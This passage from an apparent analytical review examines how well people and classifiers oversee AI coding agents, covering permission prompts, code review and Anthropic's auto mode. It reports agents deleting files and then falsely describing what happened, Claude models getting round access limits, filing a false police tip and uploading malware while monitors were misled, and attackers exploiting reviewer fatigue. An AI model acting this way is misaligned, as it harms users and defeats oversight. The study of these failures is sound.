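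Without false-alarm rates, it is also unclear why detection fell from 17 to 5 per cent during the longer sessions. If d′ stayed at 0.8, the false-alarm rate dropped from about 4 per cent to under 1 per cent, as testers became less willing to refuse anything. If the false-alarm rate instead stayed at 3 per cent, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which would suggest that testers had largely stopped reading.

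The result is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one planted command. It could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven catches all of them and the rest catch none. An employer would respond very differently to these cases, since choosing the right reviewers could solve the second.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully, and a tester who recognised the danger could reasonably have thought that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

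Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and used the result to justify changing the product's default. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) nonetheless accepted on his blog that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, though he noted that it would still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He asked for "more independent confirmation" of a different claim in the same announcement, that none of 720 attempts at prompt injection (hiding instructions for an agent in material that it reads) had succeeded against Anthropic's models with the classifier on. The experiment with testers would also benefit from independent confirmation, preferably with several planted commands per person and a count of false alarms for both the people and the classifier.

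### Experiments that counted both kinds of mistake

Two smaller experiments on approving actions did measure false alarms. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests looked harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the problem isn't visible from the request alone.

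Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action, like a conventional permission prompt. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. The sensitivity and criterion in this table follow from the published refusals:

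| Interface | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| With instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| With combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

More information seems to have made people better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and also more inclined to refuse. Only 20 people used each interface, and the difference between the last two interfaces could easily be due to chance.

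Hossain and colleagues also measured confidence, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the combined effect, mainly because participants made fewer mistakes. Their confidence remained a weak guide to which decisions were mistakes. People who always stated a confidence equal to the group's accuracy would have scored 0.216 and 0.155, respectively, and participants did only about 0.01 better than that with any of the interfaces.

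*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which people who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

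The detection rate again depends on the standard. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people approved it. They may well have noticed that nobody had asked for the call but welcomed it anyway. Approval of each of the other six actions ranged from 21 to 35 per cent, and people blocked these six 68 per cent of the time overall.

Yan's participants also rated how much control they had. People who had set standing rules for the assistant blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, but their ratings were not reliably lower than those of people who approved each action. Feeling in control was apparently weak evidence of how many unwanted actions a person had stopped.

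People in both experiments refused far more of the bad requests than Anthropic's testers did, although many of these requests were less blatant than a clearly dangerous command. Participants had much more reason to expect bad requests, which made up 50 per cent of the total in one experiment and 39 per cent in the other. They also had only 12 or 18 decisions to make and no other task. Hossain and colleagues suggest that future studies vary how common violations are, which would show how much of the difference is due to frequency.

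### Noticing an error and acting on it

A supervisor can approve a wrong action without noticing that anything is wrong, or can notice and approve it anyway. If N is the share of errors that the supervisor notices and A is the share of those that they act on, the detection rate is

H = N × A

In the study of silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, N was 45 per cent, A was 88 per cent and H was 39 per cent. For Anthropic's testers, only H is available, at 14 per cent. They might have noticed 14 per cent of the dangerous commands and refused all of those, or noticed half and refused about a quarter of those. Asking each tester afterwards whether any command had looked wrong would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

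The distinction also affects what supervisors believe about an agent's reliability. A supervisor who notices half of an agent's errors but lets most of those pass could have the same approval record as one who notices one error in seven and flags it every time. Only the first supervisor would have a fair idea of how unreliable the agent is.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made marking errors as easy as possible to notice. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were right. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was right, so the fair mark was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise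 deserved.

The outcome was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which is 3 for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged:

| | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For the harsh mark, the raw difference between the two labels is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the 22 per cent they report. For the lenient mark, the difference could easily be due to chance.

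According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the AI label made teachers less likely to correct the harsh mark. The published averages are consistent with this but do not establish it. If every teacher either restored the full 8 or left the 5 unchanged, the averages imply that 46 per cent left the colleague's mark and 53 per cent left the AI's. But the averages would be the same if every teacher raised the mark, but by slightly less when an AI had given it.

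The label was also not the main obstacle to a fair mark, since teachers left much of the error in place even when they believed a colleague had made it. Whichever label they saw, they ended up further from the fair mark when the error was lenient than when it was harsh. Many may have been unwilling to give a student 2 out of 10, or may have thought the wrong answers deserved some credit.

The reason a harsh AI got more deference is less clear. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash that people read an AI's strictness "as competence". The teachers rated the grader's ability after entering their marks, and the paper's statistical analysis attributes about 73 per cent of the label's effect to these ratings. But the paper reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. It is hard to see how perceived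 ability could explain why teachers deferred more to the grader they considered less able.

The effect of the label on harsh marks was statistically clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology, but not among the others. Megalokonomou called this "counterintuitive and concerning". However, the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and the paper advises caution in comparing them.

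Nurses in a study of intensive-care patients had the opposite problem, because they had no indication of when the AI was wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) is the researchers' own account of the study. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Sometimes they worked without AI help, and sometimes they saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, the AI's notes on the patient's vital signs, or both.

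When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants were 53 to 67 per cent better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they were 96 to 120 per cent worse. A fall of more than 100 per cent is possible if the score is the difference in concern between the two kinds of patient. For example, if participants working alone rated their concern 3 points higher on average for emergencies than for other patients, a fall of 100 per cent would mean that they rated both groups the same, and a fall of 120 per cent would mean that they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower than other patients.

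If every prediction were as good or as bad as these extremes, the AI would do more harm than good on average once somewhere between 31 and 41 per cent of its predictions were misleading. A hospital might want a much stricter limit, since one overlooked emergency can outweigh many small improvements.

The misleading predictions included cases that nurses handled easily without AI. People and AI seemed to have complementary strengths when the researchers tested them separately, but much of that advantage disappeared when the nurses saw the AI's prediction before giving their own rating. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the testers and the classifier judged the commands separately. Adding the AI's notes to its predictions did not significantly change the nurses' results, and the notes alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

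AI Frontiers reports that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and attributes the harm to a change in how they thought about the patients rather than to laziness or a decision to defer to the AI. If so, the nurses mostly failed to notice the errors, and telling them they were free to overrule the AI would probably have achieved little, though it might have helped some of the Greek teachers.

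Supervising an agent can also change what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested whether people supervising an agent that operates websites catch *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised the agent. But they also focused on the agent's path through the page and noticed less of what was around it. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, and this effort left less attention for the page itself.

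Some errors fall between the two kinds of failure. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns clinicians about unsafe prescriptions, cites experiments in which people opened information that showed the automated advice was wrong but followed the advice anyway. The paper calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that a reviewer opened the right file is therefore poor evidence that they noticed the error in it.

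## Records of human review of deployed agents

Records from ordinary use cover far more decisions than experiments do, and the people making those decisions have their own files and projects at stake. However, the records seldom show which approvals were mistakes, whereas researchers who plant a dangerous command in an experiment know which request the supervisor should refuse.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

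Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, Anthropic reported in August 2026. Anthropic takes a rate this high as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may well be true, given how few planted commands its paid testers refused, but the approval rate doesn't show it. The refusal rate is the q of the earlier formula, pH + (1 − p)F, and very different reviewers can arrive at 3 per cent. Here are three invented ones, who each answer 1,000 requests:

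| | Unsafe requests | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | Unsafe approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Reviewer who refuses at random | 20 | 1 | 29 | 19 |
| Weak reviewer of a riskier agent | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

All three have 970 approvals and 30 refusals in the log. The 97 per cent approval rate is also an average over users. If people who approve everything answered four-fifths of the prompts, and people who refuse 15 per cent answered the rest, the overall rate would be the same.

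The rate limits how many bad requests users could have caught, since they can't have caught more than they refused. If 6 per cent of prompts were for actions they should have stopped, they caught at most half of those, but if only 1 per cent were, they might have caught them all.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic cites as evidence that they review plans more closely than commands. At the very least, users do not approve everything they are shown. But they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and unwanted plans are probably much more common than unsafe commands, so closer review may explain only part of the difference in rejection rates.

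The 97 per cent figure also excludes every action that ran without a prompt. Users can write allow-rules, which let Claude Code run any shell command that matches a pattern without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one, a share that Anthropic says was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Interpreter rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with such broad rules could be about 48 per cent or about 24 per cent.

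A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A person who allows Python may believe they have permitted a few routine commands, but the settings file records only the rule. These rules also change what the approval rate measures. If people exempt the commands they consider safe, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, and a careful user should refuse more of them. An approval rate of 97 per cent would therefore be more worrying in a log that excluded routine commands than in one that included everything.

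Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of sessions in which the classifier checked the actions.

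This comparison is more useful than the approval rate because it measures consequences, but its figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 sessions with the classifier, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions per 100,000 and 7.2 sessions with the classifier. The classifier would then have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions, despite having the lower rate among flagged ones. People may also choose between the two modes based on how risky the work is.

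### What changes with experience

In February 2026, when manual approval was still the default, Anthropic published figures on how supervision varies with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

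Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. New users can object when an approval prompt appears, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On its own, the rise in auto-approval looks like growing complacency, because more work goes ahead without anyone having to look at it.

The interruption rate doesn't show what share of problems users catch unless we also know how often problems occur. Suppose new users meet a problem in 10 per cent of turns and interrupt half of those, which gives their 5 per cent interruption rate. Experienced users interrupt 9 per cent of turns. If they meet problems as often as new users do, they catch nine in ten, but if they give the agent harder work and meet problems in 30 per cent of turns, they catch only three in ten. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible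 reason for the higher rate.

Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32 per cent figure also applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 per cent of turns.

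It would help to know how often people interrupt auto-approved sessions, because the experienced users who interrupt may not be the ones who have turned the prompts off. In that case, some experienced users are monitoring actively and others hardly at all. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who were disappointed with the agent would rarely have used it that much.

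Some increase in trust may have been justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with a defect that neither the user nor Claude noticed would count as a success.

People seem to supervise agents less on more complicated tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were at least somewhat involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

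### Reviewers of agent-written code

Code review leaves a fuller record than permission prompts do, because reviewers also write comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in public software projects during 2025. They sorted the 11,429 reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into tenths:

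| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The third row was calculated by subtraction. These approval rates are much lower than Claude Code's mainly because most reviews gave no verdict. Among reviews that gave one, the approval rate rose from 71 to 88 per cent. When Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier and later reviews, they found that 52 per cent of reviewers had become more approving, 28 per cent had become less approving and 20 per cent had not changed.

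The median time between an agent opening a pull request and a person reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. This includes time spent waiting, so a change that sits overnight and gets a ten-second glance in the morning counts as a slow review. The increase therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that people had stopped reading the changes.

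Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserve more trust, felt pressure to approve because of a growing backlog, or got into the habit of approving with little inspection. Yu and colleagues favour habit because comments declined, and declined most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

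The weakness in this argument is that comments reflect the problems a reviewer found and chose to mention, not how closely they looked. Suppose the early changes contained two problems each and reviewers commented on half of them. A drop to 0.79 comments could mean that reviewers now notice only 40 per cent of the problems. It could equally mean that they still notice half, but each change now contains about 1.6 problems. In the second case, too, the people whose agents improved most would approve more and comment less.

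Improvement in the agents is a serious alternative explanation for the rise in approval, especially since all four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have become more lenient about all code, but the same pattern could appear if the agents improved and the human programmers did not. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by about 9 percentage points each. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that the reviewers changed, though all three agents could have improved over the same months. The typical size of a pull request did not fall, but this does not rule out an improvement in the quality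 of the code.

The most direct evidence against the explanation that approval rose because agents improved is a statistical analysis in which approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. However, the two are hard to separate in these data, because each person's later reviews also have later dates and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer. Reviewers and their colleagues may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality and that rising approval would be rational if agents had improved. An audit of early and late changes could measure code quality directly.

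### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files, or could be made to do so. Most came from GitHub issue pages. Harm had definitely occurred in 158 cases, while the others described a demonstrated attack or a flaw with no known victim.

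Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (6 reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effects depend on the script's contents. A user may read that prompt carefully and still learn nothing useful, and their decision looks the same as a careless one in an approval log.

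Error rates can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. The figures also don't show how much protection prompts provide. If a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, about a quarter of the damage would occur in them even if prompts made no difference. The 80 auto-approved cases are 28 per cent of the total, but this can't be compared directly with the share of sessions run without prompts, because the reports cover 13 products and Zhong and colleagues counted causes rather than settings.

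Of the reports that made clear when the user noticed the harm, 83 per cent described harm noticed at once, 10 per cent harm noticed later and 8 per cent harm the user never noticed. The true share noticed at once is almost certainly lower, since someone who never notices a missing file does not report it. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. In 68 per cent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11 per cent it gave a false account of what had happened.

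### Checks in a biology laboratory

Logs and incident reports rarely describe what a reviewer was looking at. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well coding agents do ordinary lab work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group.

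The agent's final numbers were within the permitted margin, so they would have passed a check of the output. When the researchers reconstructed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. Suppose the light changed the speeds of five flies by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 millimetres per second. The average change is 5, so an agent that used only the third fly would get the right answer, but one that used only the fifth would be wrong by 60 per cent. Someone reading only a log of outputs would count the run as correct, although it was an error by the laboratory's standard.

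Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher's quick check was to plot the two front legs. The lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the researcher also described a mistake that this plot could miss. Indexing starts at zero in Python and at one in MATLAB, another programming language, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the legs still alternate. A reviewer who always looks at the plot may catch most gross mistakes but almost none of these shifts.

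The researchers also disagreed about how much of the method to include in their instructions. One worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. An error rate measured with such a prompt may understate the rate for colleagues who write shorter prompts.

Fieldwork like this shows how a competent check can miss an error, but not how often that happens. Passi and Singh selected these cases to illustrate the difficulties of oversight. The people they observed also examine agents' work as part of their research, so they probably look more closely than most users.

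### Errors found months later

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified "to date" had minimal impact, but there may be others it has not found.

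Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which asked for information about the murder. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A reviewer who checked only for explicit breaches of those rules might therefore have passed the tip.

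A spam filter caught the tip and no investigator received it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". During those 72 days, any estimate of the model's error rate based on known incidents would have omitted this one.

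A search of old logs can itself miss errors, as an earlier case shows. In September, Anthropic described its search for incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to have no internet access. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

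Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is weak evidence of a high detection rate, since a search that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The result also does not show how many milder errors there were, such as the false tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe.

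Automated reviewers can also be misled by a model's account of its own work. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the incident that most concerned the company, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, the monitors concluded that the actions did no real harm.

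## Models and tests of better oversight designs

An oversight design is worth adopting if people catch more errors with it, raise few extra false alarms, and end up with more accurate beliefs about the agent and their own checking. Researchers rarely measure all of these at once, and a single measure can be misleading. The redesigned trace display, for instance, slightly improved overall accuracy, but people caught no more errors and became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

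### Asking less often

One response to tired reviewers is to show them fewer requests. Turan models a guard that gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run, and sends the rest to a person. The person becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

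r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 100 per cent reliable for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent at the 65th.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, of which 10 are dangerous. The guard is fairly good at ranking them, and the dangerous requests it passes on are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue. These are the results for three invented settings:

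| Requests shown | Dangerous ones among them | Reviewer's average reliability | Dangerous ones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 60 | 8 | 79% | 6.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 |

The reviewer stops more dangerous requests at the middle setting than at any other, and looks at only 52 harmless requests instead of 190. This result depends on the guard's ranking. If the guard picked 60 requests at random, only three would be dangerous on average. The reviewer would stop two or three of those, fewer than if the guard had shown everything.

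Turan ran this kind of calculation on a real guard's scores for the 125 test actions. With a capacity of 25, the best setting was for the guard to send 64 per cent of all actions to the reviewer, which let 42 per cent of dangerous actions through, compared with 57 per cent when it sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the best setting was to send 72 per cent, which let 22 per cent of dangerous actions through, compared with 39 per cent when it sent everything.

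The guard's scores were measured, but the reviewer was simulated. Safety peaks below full escalation because of the model's assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages also can't be applied to ordinary work, since about two-thirds of the test actions needed a person's attention.

Turan acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect. If reliability in the example fell from 17 to 5 per cent over the same 40 reviews, the middle setting would still be best, but the reviewer would stop only about one of the ten dangerous requests. That is roughly the range of reliability that Anthropic's testers showed. Asking reviewers less often reduces fatigue, but it does little to help those who miss most errors even when fresh.

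An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalates 88 per cent of harmless actions tires the reviewer so quickly that the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalates 26 per cent, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. Both escalation rates come from the test actions. However, the more lenient guard also lets more dangerous actions run without review, so an attacker might do better to choose an action with a low risk score.

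Nobody has tested how such a guard affects reviewers' beliefs. In the example, 5 per cent of all requests are dangerous, but 13 per cent of the 60 requests the reviewer sees are dangerous. Research on rare targets suggests that this higher share would make the reviewer more willing to refuse. But a reviewer who judged the agent by these requests alone would overestimate how dangerous it is.

### Warnings and reliability figures

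Telling people that an AI makes mistakes takes less work than redesigning the approval process. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, and an AI's recommendation appeared above each picture. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, or 16.7 per cent, and all 10 had the same mix of colours.

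In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest got no figure. In this table, the middle column is the average for the five kinds of sample on which the AI was right:

| What students read | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Estimated AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
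| 80% correct | 20% | 1.2% | 35.0% |
| No figure | 29% | 1.0% | 22.3% |

Students who read "20 per cent wrong" detected 87 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 71 per cent for students given no figure, and their false-alarm rate hardly rose. The difference in detection was statistically clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between the groups given those two messages could easily be due to chance.

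The group without a figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, yet followed its wrong advice most often. A person can know roughly how often an AI errs without knowing which recommendations are wrong. A warning about the troublesome mix of colours might have helped more, but the experiments did not include one.

The average estimate of 35 per cent is odd because this group had just read the equivalent of 20 per cent. Some students may have entered the share of correct recommendations by mistake. If a quarter of the group had answered 80 and the rest 20, the average would be 35. Such a mix-up would also fit the spread of answers, which was much wider in this group than in the others.

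A general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" had mixed results. In the second experiment, with 198 people, those who read the warning followed about 17 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 30 per cent among those who did not. In the third experiment, the rates were almost the same, at 32 and 35 per cent. People who classified the same samples without AI got only 4 per cent wrong, so the recommendations were causing errors on an easy task. The warning seemed to help after the AI was switched off. People who had read it then misclassified 15 per cent of samples of this kind, compared with 24 per cent among those who had not.

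The evidence on giving people reliability figures is also mixed. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people trusted an AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations when they learned its performance, whether it was stated as "20% error" or "80% accuracy". This added caution is an improvement only if people reject more wrong advice than right advice. But in an experiment on supervising automation, people performed better when they received accurate percentages for its reliability.

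### Making people think before they accept

Mitchell and colleagues recommend interrupting supervisors at important moments. A supervisor might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users might switch off such prompts if they could. Their recommendations for agents are proposals, and they do not report detection or false-alarm rates for them.

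Committing to an answer first could also lead people to reject good advice. Most of the students who judged photographs of soldiers before seeing an aid's verdicts later chose their own answers over the aid's, even though the aid was far more accurate.

An agent can still influence people who have already taken a side. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each analytical decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent argued for it honestly. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of these decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's lean also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

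Since both options were defensible, this experiment cannot show how many errors people would catch, but it does suggest that they underestimate the agent's influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The researchers did not ask for a written commitment beforehand, so a formal version of that prompt might still work better.

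### A classifier in place of the approver

In March 2026, Anthropic let users hand approvals to a second model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter designed to err toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere:

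| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which adds reasoning, removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. It moved the criterion and also improved the system's ability to tell unwanted actions from harmless ones. If all the ordinary actions were harmless, adding this stage raises d′ for the real unwanted actions from about 2.9 to 3.6.

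With only 52 actions, the 95 per cent interval for the 17 per cent miss rate is roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The true rate may also be higher because Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which are probably harder to recognise.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent to get an action approved by arguing for it, but it also means the classifier cannot always determine where the agent got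 a file name or a job number.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the classifier will block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, along with 40 harmless ones. These false alarms do little harm because the agent usually finds another way to do the task without asking anybody.

In March, Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and recommended it mainly to those who had turned approvals off. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. This followed the study in which paid testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier blocked. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

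Before the August change, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The announcement does not give the strengthened version's false-alarm rate, so some of the gain may have come from the classifier blocking more readily. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

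The effect on users' beliefs is unknown. Users now see fewer of the agent's actions, and they cannot tell from a block whether the action was dangerous. They could easily take a session without interruptions as proof that both models are reliable.

### Supervisors that can intervene

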